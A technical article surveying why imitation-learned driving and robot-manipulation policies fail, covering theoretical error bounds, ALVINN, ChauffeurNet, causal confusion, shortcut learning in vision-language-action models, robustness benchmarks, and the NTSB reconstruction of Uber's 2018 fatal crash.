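### When longer tasks are no harder to imitate

Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from an error rate per decision. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the number of demonstrations and reach a much more favourable result:

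J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8 R ln( 2|Π| / δ ) / n

J is again a total reward, R is the largest reward possible in one run, and n is the number of demonstrated runs. |Π| is the number of candidate policies available to training, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With a million candidates and a δ of 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee that the policy loses at most 1 percent of R, whether a run has 100 decisions or 10,000. If R itself grows with the length of the run, the loss grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

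The improvement comes from counting whole runs instead of single decisions. The policy and the expert pass through the same situations until the policy first departs from the expert's choice, so the probability that a run contains a departure is the same whichever of them is in control. Foster and colleagues train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the recorded actions a low probability. They show that with enough demonstrations this makes runs with a departure rare, and each such run can lose at most R. Ross and Bagnell's result still holds, because a given error rate per decision can still cause losses that grow with the square of the run's length.

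The favourable bound assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the candidate policies include a perfect copy of the expert, and that the policy uses the same network at every step. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better in general. If the expert's choices vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Human drivers' choices do vary, and drivers may also react to something the car's cameras miss, in which case no policy that depends on those cameras can copy them perfectly.

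Steering adds another difficulty because it is continuous. If the expert turns the wheel 3.00 degrees and the policy turns it 3.01, an exact comparison counts this as an error. A very accurate policy can still differ from the expert at every step, which makes Foster's guarantee useless for an expert of this kind.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure the size of the errors instead. They construct a family of tasks in which disturbances die out quickly, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. For any learning method that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, at least one of these tasks leads to an error of at least

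c · min( 1.05^H · ε_n , a fixed ceiling )

where H is the number of decisions, ε_n is an error that training can reach on the expert's own data with n demonstrations, and c is a constant. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 decisions and about 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each system's expert makes corrections that would destabilize the other system. To imitate well, a policy has to reproduce these corrections, but in one of the systems they enlarge every deviation. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly.

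More complicated policies can avoid this result. Some output several actions at a time (action chunking), and diffusion policies draw their actions from a learned distribution that can have several peaks. In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved them further. But all the learned policies eventually did worse than random actions, whose effects the system damped out. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a system is unstable by itself, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential error growth.

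These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that ordinary driving is one of them. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found that the loss did not grow with the length of the run. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning is enough when the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Developers of self-driving vehicles had been adding that kind of variety by hand since around 1990.

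### ALVINN and its shifted images

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained the first version entirely on 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. Its inputs were a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder. On new artificial images, its output was close to the correct direction about 90 percent of the time. It then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. This was an early success for sim-to-real transfer, but on a single path.

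Pomerleau also reports, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, that differences between artificial and real images often led to poor driving. For example, a network trained on artificial roads that were less curved than the real one could not cope with a sharp bend. More complicated roads would have needed a far more elaborate image generator.

Pomerleau therefore trained the network on a person's driving instead. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* records that by November 1990 the network could learn a road in under five minutes. But a good driver supplies no examples of returning to the middle of the road, a gap Pomerleau had warned about in 1989. A long straight stretch could also make the network forget how to handle bends.

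To fill the first gap, a program shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven times to the left and seven to the right. It moved nearby parts of the road further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. For each shifted image, it also changed the recorded steering direction to one that would bring the van back. This gave the network examples from up to 1.75 metres to either side without the person having to leave the middle of the road.

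The program stored 200 examples to keep the network from forgetting how to drive through bends. Each new camera image and its 14 shifted copies replaced the 10 old examples the network already handled best and 5 others chosen at random.

Networks trained this way drove the van on dirt tracks, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time and at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau does not compare driving with and without the shifted images, so their contribution is unmeasured. The method also covers only the van's position on the road, and not other mistakes such as braking too late behind a lorry.

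### ChauffeurNet

Nearly three decades later, Waymo researchers tested whether a very large number of demonstrations would make such tricks unnecessary. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained on about 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to 60 days at the wheel. A separate perception system supplied a map-like view from above, with other road users drawn as boxes, so the network did not process camera images. The network chose a path for the next two seconds, and conventional software turned that path into steering and acceleration.

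Imitation alone was not enough to teach the policy to pass a car parked on a narrow street. In simulation, the vehicle would either hit the parked car or stop behind it and stay there, although there was room to pass.

Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some of the recorded drives. They moved the middle of a trajectory by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. The network was not supposed to copy those, so the team added penalties for overlapping another road user and for leaving the road. The total training loss was

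L = w_imit · L_imit + w_env · L_env

where L_imit measures the difference from the expert, L_env contains the added penalties and some supporting prediction tasks, and the two w's are weights. In the final version, the team set w_imit to zero for a random half of the examples, so that on those the network had only to avoid bad outcomes.

They compared five versions in closed-loop simulation, where the network's own choices determined what happened next. Each test had 20 variations.

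| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Hits the car about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never |
| Altered drives added | Hits the car about half the time | In the slower half of cases |
| Penalties added as well | Hits the car about half the time | In the slower half of cases |
| Same, with less weight on imitation | Hits the car about half the time | Always |
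| Same, with imitation switched off for half the examples | Hits the car 10% of the time | Always |

The results for returning to the lane fit the theory well. The network learned to recover only when its training included examples that started from a bad position, even though it already had tens of millions of good examples. Avoiding the parked car also required a direct penalty for collisions, which had to take precedence over imitating the demonstrations. The 10% collision rate represents only two collisions in 20 attempts, and Bansal and colleagues point out that in some variations the car started too fast for any driver to pass safely.

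The version with less weight on imitation did better behind a slow car than the final version, which twice tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road. The final version also matched recorded human driving less closely than pure imitation did, although it drove much better.

The team then ran the final version on a real car, in place of the usual planning software. It handled turns and stop signs and drove for long stretches without drifting off its path, but the team gives no failure rate. They write that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. It could not handle U-turns, and it had trouble merging from side roads because its view extended only 64 metres ahead.

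### Copying the wrong cue

ChauffeurNet also received the car's own recent movements as an input, which caused a different kind of failure. In the recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can predict the stop from the slowing alone and ignore the sign. When that network drives, nothing makes it start slowing down, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues removed the past movements from half of the training examples to force the network to use other cues. They tested the final version in 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and it responded correctly every time.

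de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem. They give the example of a network trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, and a pedestrian in front of the car makes no difference. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian. Causal confusion means relying on such a cue, which accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

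The most common cue of this kind is the previous action. Suppose a driver cruises for 55 seconds and brakes for 5, with ten decisions per second. A policy that always repeats the last action matches the recording in about 598 of 600 decisions, missing only the start and end of braking. But when driving the car itself, it would never begin to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and finds it widespread in policies that receive a history of past observations.

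De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations and gave some of them the previous action as an extra input. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. When they had to act, those with the extra input needed far more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

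They also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions as input.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but all three measures of actual driving favour the policy with less information.

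Removing the misleading input is difficult because developers may not know which one it is, and a car's past movements also contain useful information. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that gave the best results when the policy acted or when an expert checked its choices. In two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. DAgger can also correct the problem, because the expert labels situations where the cue doesn't match the right action, such as when a pedestrian is ahead but the brake light is off. But it needed hundreds of expert labels on the easier task and tens of thousands on the other. In the Atari games, de Haan's method worked only by trying out the policies, not by asking the expert. The method has so far worked only on tasks where the researchers had added the misleading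 cue themselves.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in a more realistic setting, without deliberately adding a misleading cue. They worked entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator, so differences between simulation and reality cannot explain the failures. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn right", and it output the steering, throttle and brake.

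A car waiting at a red light has a speed of zero, and the expert keeps it there for almost the whole wait. The data therefore strongly link zero speed with no throttle. A policy that learns this link stops at the light and stays there after the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. Developers cannot simply remove the speed input, because the policy needs it to decide whether to accelerate or brake.

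More training data made the problem worse. When the team trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the policies with more data had a larger share of attempts that failed because the car stood still for at least the last 8 seconds, with no sign of using the throttle. Most of the best results came from policies trained on only 10 hours, particularly in dense traffic and in an unfamiliar town or weather. The extra hours mostly repeated common situations, so they gave the policy more examples of a stopped car staying stopped and few new examples of one setting off.

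As a partial remedy, the team trained the network both to drive and to estimate the car's speed from the image. This made the network more likely to detect visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as the free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light. The success rates below come from a town and weather absent from training. An attempt counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a collision.

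| Traffic | Without speed estimation | With speed estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 13% | 24% |

The improvement is large only on empty roads. It is too small to mean much in regular traffic, and results in dense traffic varied considerably between runs. Some cars still failed to start moving.

Chance also had a large effect on how the trained networks drove. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. In dense traffic, one tended to run into the vehicles ahead, while the other had fewer collisions but often stopped for no reason and ran out of time.

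### Practice in the policy's own situations

Developers now commonly combine recorded driving with closed-loop training in a simulator, as in the method Nebot and Berrio Perez describe and in Waymo's current system. Bansal and colleagues argued in 2018 that exploring rare and difficult situations in simulation, perhaps by reinforcement learning, would be the key to further progress.

Closed-loop training deals with both problems in this section. Like DAgger, it trains the policy in the situations its own errors lead to, but it uses a reward instead of the expert's labels. It also removes the advantage of a misleading cue. A car that stays stopped at a green light matches most of the recorded moments at zero speed, but it earns no reward for progress.

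The drawback is that the policy again depends on a simulator. Other simulated drivers have to react as people would, or the policy may learn to merge into gaps that real drivers would not leave. When Bansal and colleagues tested ChauffeurNet on recorded drives, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the simulated car did.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) calls causal confusion a persistent hazard of imitation learning, including for robot arms. Researchers disagree about the cause of these failures, and some attribute them to the distribution shift that a policy's own actions create rather than to a wrong cue. According to the same paper, each known case has needed its own fix or expensive expert help during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. In one design the paper analyses,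 the network can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of extra data would remove the shortcut.

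## Manipulation policies that fail when the scene changes

People usually record demonstrations for a robot arm at one table with a fixed camera. A policy trained on those recordings can do well by memorising where things are in the picture. It may then fail when somebody bumps the camera or puts a mug a few centimetres further away, even though the task is the same.

### How a policy learns the scene instead of the task

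Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They took π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and trained it further on two sets of demonstrations with a physical arm. Each set used one camera position, one object and one written instruction, all different from those in the other set. When the team gave the second set's instruction with the camera in the first set's position, the arm tended to carry out the first set's instruction. With camera and instruction mismatched, the policy succeeded only 20 percent of the time.

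In training, the camera position had always revealed which task to do, so the policy could ignore the text. Shortcut learning means coming to rely on a cue like this. Xing and colleagues divide a policy's observations into u, the part that should determine the action a, and v, the part that should not. Here u is the instruction and the object's position, and v is the camera position. A policy π has learned a shortcut if

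π(a | u, v) ≠ π(a | u)

so that a change in v alone can change what the arm does. The danger arises when u and v are statistically linked in the training data.

### Two earlier studies on physical robots

Julian, Swanson and colleagues tested how well a grasping policy coped with changes to the robot and its surroundings in *Never Stop Learning* (2020). The policy, trained with reinforcement learning on about 608,000 real grasps, succeeded in 86 percent of attempts on a difficult set of objects absent from training.

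Mild changes made no difference to the arm's success rate. The team tried a work surface of another colour, household lamps, and a gripper mounted 5 centimetres to one side. They then made each change more severe until the success rate clearly fell, and retrained the policy on grasps attempted under the new conditions.

| Change | Success before retraining | Success after retraining on 800 grasps |
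|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% |
| Checkerboard pattern under the objects | 50% | 90% |
| Very bright lamp level with the work surface | 32% | 63% |
| Gripper 1 cm longer and much narrower | 75% | 69% |
| Gripper mounted 10 cm to one side | 43% | 98% |
| Completely transparent bottles | 49% | 66% |

On the checkerboard, the arm often tried to grasp the edges of the squares. With the bottles, it often closed the gripper where two of them touched, as if it could not tell the inside of a bottle from the outside. Retraining on 800 grasps, roughly a day's work for the robot, recovered much of the loss, so most of the skill had survived. Networks that started from random values and got the same retraining reached at most 37 percent.

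The figures are noisy. With the longer gripper, retraining on 25 grasps gave a 93 percent success rate, while retraining on 800 gave only 69 percent. Julian and colleagues' headline results are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever number of grasps worked best for each change.

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, ranked scene changes by how much they reduced a policy's success. They trained the policy to imitate 115,000 human demonstrations on a wheeled robot with one arm, then tested whether it could pick up a named object from a cabinet top. It succeeded 91.7 percent of the time in familiar conditions, 88.9 percent with new backgrounds, 83.3 percent with new lighting and 80.6 percent with new objects nearby. A new table texture cut success to 52.8 percent, and turning the robot's head, which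 held the camera, cut it to 45.8 percent.

The team covered the background and the table with the same patterned paper, so the pattern cannot explain why the table mattered more. The training data may explain part of the ranking, because the recordings contained many backgrounds but only one head position. In a simulated version of the study, the largest loss shrank from 40 percentage points to less than 10 when the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100.

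### Simulated tests of vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models train on far more varied data, and four of them score between 97.1 and 98.6 percent on LIBERO, the standard simulated benchmark, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). But LIBERO's test scenes barely differ from its training scenes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in one group of ten tasks. In six of them, the target object starts at the same point in all 50 test scenes, less than a millimetre from its starting point in the training demonstrations, so a policy could pass each of those tasks by memorising a single reaching movement.

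Two benchmarks from October 2025 alter the scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* changes seven things, one at a time. Its original tests gave these success rates for three well-known models:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% |
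| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Layout of objects | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT benefits from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. A version without the wrist camera scored 16.8 percent when the scene camera moved. Three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts with the scene camera blacked out and the wrist camera on.

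Some of the benchmark's camera shifts are large, although its paper describes the changes as modest. They include swinging the camera far around the scene and doubling its distance, so the camera row is weaker evidence of brittleness. Changes can also make each other worse. If two changes each left a model with 80 percent of its usual success, and their effects were independent, both together would leave 64 percent. For OpenVLA-OFT, combinations generally left less than this calculation predicts. In Xie and colleagues' own simulation, by contrast, two changes together usually did no more harm than the more harmful one alone.

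Ide and colleagues found a flaw in *LIBERO-Plus*. Its software adds codes to about 85 percent of the instructions, so a model may receive a request to pick up soup followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing the codes changed the scores of eight models, among them π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, by at most 8.2 percentage points, so the codes cannot explain their large losses. But removing them raised the success rate of one version of SmolVLA, a small model, from 7.3 to 59.0 percent on one group of tasks.

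*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested robot policies by changing the appearance and position of objects, the wording of instructions, the task and the surroundings. With objects in new positions, the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA dropped to zero, while π0.5, π0's successor, kept a rate of 38 percent on one group of tasks. Combining familiar tasks also caused failures. A model that could put a bowl on a stove, and could turn the stove on, failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

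### Models that ignored the instruction

Rewording the instructions reduced success less than moving the camera did. The models may have interpreted the new wording correctly, or they may not have been using the text at all. *LIBERO-Plus* includes two tests that distinguish these explanations. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks where it had to pick up a named object, and much worse only on the longest tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm usually reached for the original object.

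Zhou and colleagues saw the same behaviour in individual demonstrations. A model told to pick up salad dressing made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". It also reached for the usual spot after they removed the bottle, and when they put a can of soup there, it grasped the soup. These demonstrations illustrate the failure but don't measure how often it happens.

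### Why a million demonstrations can still teach shortcuts

Many of these models were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded attempts from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its component datasets and found that the images within each one varied far less than in ordinary photo collections, and that the datasets hardly overlapped. A laboratory typically records a few tasks in one room with its own camera arrangement, so a model can predict which tasks are likely from the look of the room.

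For two equally large datasets with no objects or camera positions in common, the team derived a measure of how closely the camera position is tied to the object:

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

Ī runs from 0, where object and camera position are unrelated, to 1, where each determines the other. C is the total variety within the datasets, the sum of the entropies of the objects and of the camera positions in each. With one object and one camera position per dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common camera positions per dataset, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī is one third. The camera position still identifies a recording's dataset, but that only narrows the object down to four possibilities.

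The formula assumes that every camera position occurs with every object in the dataset. Otherwise, extra variety can do harm. In one simulated experiment, the team increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations fell to zero because the camera position now identified the task exactly.

Letting the datasets overlap weakens the link further. In the experiment with the physical arm, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both camera positions. Success on the mismatched combinations rose from 20 to 75 percent, although none of the new recordings showed them. The extra demonstrations may have helped only because there were more of them. But the team also raised success to 55 percent without any new robot recordings, by generating artificial views of the existing demonstrations from the other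 camera position.

The evidence is weaker for the full Open X-Embodiment collection. Three models trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, but they reached for a Coke can instead, a task that occurs in only one of the component datasets. This looks like a shortcut, but Xing and colleagues did not identify which cue the models were using.

### Which weaknesses had shrunk by late 2026

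Newer models perform much better under the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. *CogACT2* (2026), published in November, reports an overall score of 84.4 percent for π0.5, compared with 53.6 percent for π0 on the finished benchmark a year earlier. With a moved camera, π0.5 succeeded 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.8 percent for π0. With a new starting pose, the rates were 73.6 and 6.0 percent. *ΔWAM* (2026), which describes a model published in October, reports 87.8 percent overall and 96.2 percent with a new starting pose. Large viewpoint changes and rearranged scenes remain difficult for that model.

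Models still differ widely in how well they handle moved objects. Ide and colleagues shifted the target by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the placements where a separate model succeeded at least three quarters of the time, which shows that the tasks were still possible. π0.5's standard score of 98.2 percent fell to 89.5 percent, while X-VLA's fell from 97.8 to 22.1 percent.

Part of the difference came from how often a model processed new images. By default, π0.5 carries out 50 movements, lasting two and a half seconds, before it processes another image. It succeeded on 40.2 percent of the moved objects with that setting, and on 89.5 percent when it processed a new image after every 10 movements. The same change did not help X-VLA.

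Further training can also bring the weakness back. When Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 on extra demonstrations of a single task, it still succeeded every time in the standard scenes, but its success rate with moved objects fell from 93.3 to 34.7 percent. A factory that adapts a general model to its own product could lose robustness without noticing if it tests the model only with objects in their usual places.

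Models also seem to follow instructions better. Ide and colleagues gave models the instruction for another task in the same scene. Every model they tested completed the requested task in at least 75.8 percent of attempts, and none ever did the original task. But the ten tasks in this test shared a single scene in training, so the models had to learn to tell them apart by the text. In the soup test, a model could identify the task from the picture alone. The improvement may be due as much to the choice of tasks as to the models. SmolVLA also followed the swapped instructions, but adding two irrelevant words to an instruction cut its success on another group of tasks by 31.8 percentage points.

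*OpenRUA* (2026) achieved the highest of these scores on Zhou's benchmark, an 87.0 percent success rate, without a learned robot policy. It uses Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose language model, to control the robot through its software interface, and it had no demonstrations of these scenes to memorise. On longer household tasks it succeeded only 28.1 percent of the time, though it did about as well on tasks from the benchmark's training set as on others. A learned policy, RLDX-1, scored 5.0 percent on the tasks it had not trained on.

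Policies still score low on tests that go further from the training data. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) reports an average score of 22.3 percent for 12 models given no extra training, and larger models were not consistently better. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which tests everyday physical reasoning, no policy exceeded 30 percent on any task, and models with very different designs tended to fail in the same ways. These failures may therefore come partly from something the models share, such as their training data.

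### Trials on physical robots

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab tested a released version of π0 on their own robot arm in a kitchen the policy had not trained in. *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild* covers more than 300 trials on tasks the researchers improvised. On average, the robot got 42.3 percent of the way through a task. It fully completed 24 percent of pick-and-place attempts.

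The model handled some changes that had caused earlier systems to fail. It picked up a transparent bottle, found a toy fish against a colourful background and kept working while people moved behind it, all without camera calibration. GRASP Lab considers even a success rate of 20 to 50 percent on simple tasks a major advance for a controller that anyone can download and run.

But success depended heavily on wording. The robot always closed a toy toilet when told to close its white lid, but never when told to "close the toilet". Given a string of random letters, it picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in the data used to adapt the model to this kind of arm. This agrees with the simulated tests in which models acted on nonsense instructions, and suggests that the model defaults to whatever was common in training.

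When told to open a drawer, the arm sometimes gripped the handle and froze, much like the simulated cars that stayed stopped at green lights. In most training images of a hand on a handle, nothing is moving, so staying still is the most likely action. The model also has no memory of how long the arm has been still. Its developers suggested having it sometimes choose a less likely action, which might start the pull.

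Siemens tried to make a vision-language-action model reliable at a single job. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes the setup at the company's Erlangen factory, where two robot arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and pack it into a box. The team trained the model, π0.5, on 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of work. It also installed lamps and fixed the box and the bin in place so the policy would not have to handle changes in lighting or layout.

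The results still fell short of expectations. In 65 percent of the failed attempts, the robot left some of the bag's contents on top of the product, where they would stop the box from closing. In 23 percent, it picked up several bags at once. Much of the trouble behind these failures came from the bags, which bend, hide their contents and have edges that are hard to see. The fixed surroundings removed some variation, but every bag in the pile was different.

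Siemens also recorded 242 demonstrations of error recovery, in which operators first steered the robot into a failure by hand. The team now thinks these failures may differ from those the policy gets into by itself, a mismatch that DAgger was designed to avoid. The team recommends letting the policy run until it fails, then having a person take over.

More recent models may do better on physical robots. *LM-X* (2026) reports an average success rate of 73.5 percent on seven tasks with four types of robot, compared with 36.4 percent for π0.5 after training on the same demonstrations. The developers ran these trials themselves, with 20 attempts per task, and chose some of their model's settings separately for each task. Independent comparisons are becoming easier through projects such as *RoboArena* (2025), in which evaluators in different places compare two policies without knowing which is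 which.

### More varied data or a sense of touch

Many developers expect more varied data to fix these failures, and several experiments support this. In Xie's simulations, the losses in performance shrank as the number of training environments grew. On the physical robot, adding recordings of unrelated tasks, such as opening a fridge, made the policy better at picking up objects in new surroundings. In *LIBERO-Plus*, retraining a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 percent.

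The same retraining raised success with a new starting pose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent, so variety helped with some changes more than others. As Xing's experiments showed, badly arranged variety can even make a policy less robust. Changing the training method can also help. *ΔWAM* did well on changed starting poses without large-scale pretraining on robot data, using a method that gives more weight to errors in the directions that matter for the robot's movement.

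Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, argued in September 2025 that video without touch cannot teach dexterity. A video of somebody peeling an egg shows where the fingers go but gives only indirect evidence of how hard they press or when the shell begins to slip, and collecting more videos will not supply that information if none of them record it.

Some of π0's mistakes fit this argument. In the Pennsylvania trials, it sometimes pressed too hard on a person's finger and gripped a heavy plastic bottle too weakly. GRASP Lab attributes these errors partly to the lack of touch sensing and suggests adding tactile sensors or a separate force controller. But the lab did not test the same policy with touch sensors, and it notes that the gripper was poorly suited to some objects.

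OpenAI's robot hand turned a block and a cube without touch sensors, which counts against the stronger claim that dexterity always requires them. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's argument, because the hand learned in simulation rather than from video and used motion capture to track its fingertips. π0 didn't learn from video alone either, since its training data included the movements that human operators commanded.

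The Siemens trial gives mixed evidence on the value of touch sensing. The team traced many failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag, and its proposed improvements include another camera angle and a memory, but no touch sensors. But some failures involved contact that a camera can easily miss, such as when the hook on a cable's plug caught on the instruction manual and kept the parts from sliding into the box. To measure how much touch matters, researchers would have to train the same policy on the same demonstrations with and without tactile readings, and test both versions on objects that slip, bend or catch.

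## Crashes in which a self-driving car misread an unfamiliar situation

A robot arm that misjudges an unfamiliar scene usually drops something, but a car can kill somebody within seconds. When a self-driving car has a serious crash, the system may have lacked data, but engineers may also have written a bad rule, given the car no safe response for when its software is wrong, or relied on a human supervisor who was not watching. Developers often call the situation an "edge case", meaning an event so rare that nobody could have prepared the system for it. That explanation treats the crash as a lack of data, which more driving or simulation should fix.

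Investigators have reconstructed several crashes in enough detail to compare these explanations. They traced none of the crashes to a simulator, and they often did not specify which parts of the software were learned.

### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 70 kilometres per hour, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The road was dry and lit, and the automated driving system reported no faults. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

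Uber's software combined lidar, radar and camera data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal associated with that label and from the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or route.

The software generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if it kept the label "pedestrian". Whenever a label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier tracking history.

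The table follows the investigators' timeline. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are theirs, and the others follow from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
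| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, but each time it gave the woman a new label, it had only one. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software still predicted the wrong path, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later she had walked into its planned path.

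The NTSB does not specify which parts of the software were neural networks. The labels probably came from a learned classifier, and its training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles at night. The goals and the loss of tracking history were part of the design, and Uber changed both after the crash.

Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its drivers told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for them. At the crash site, a decorative brick path on the central strip looked like a walkway, and signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 116 metres away. It was therefore foreseeable that someone would cross there, even if a pedestrian with a bicycle may have been unusual.

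### Stopping distance and the delay before braking

A car that brakes steadily from speed v at a deceleration a stops after

d = v² / (2a)

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At 19 metres per second, roughly the car's speed shortly before the crash, the stopping distance is 19² / (2 × 7), or about 26 metres. The radar first detected the pedestrian at 107 metres, about four times that distance, but the car was only 22 metres from the pedestrian by the time the software predicted a collision.

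The software then began what Uber called action suppression, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report by a group that included an Uber manager and a Volvo director. If avoiding a collision required unusually hard braking, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise make its cars brake violently. If the hazard remained after a second, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently.

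The software therefore waited one second without alerting the driver, although the wait was partly meant to give the driver time to react. It sounded the alert when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian, and the car hit her at 63 kilometres per hour.

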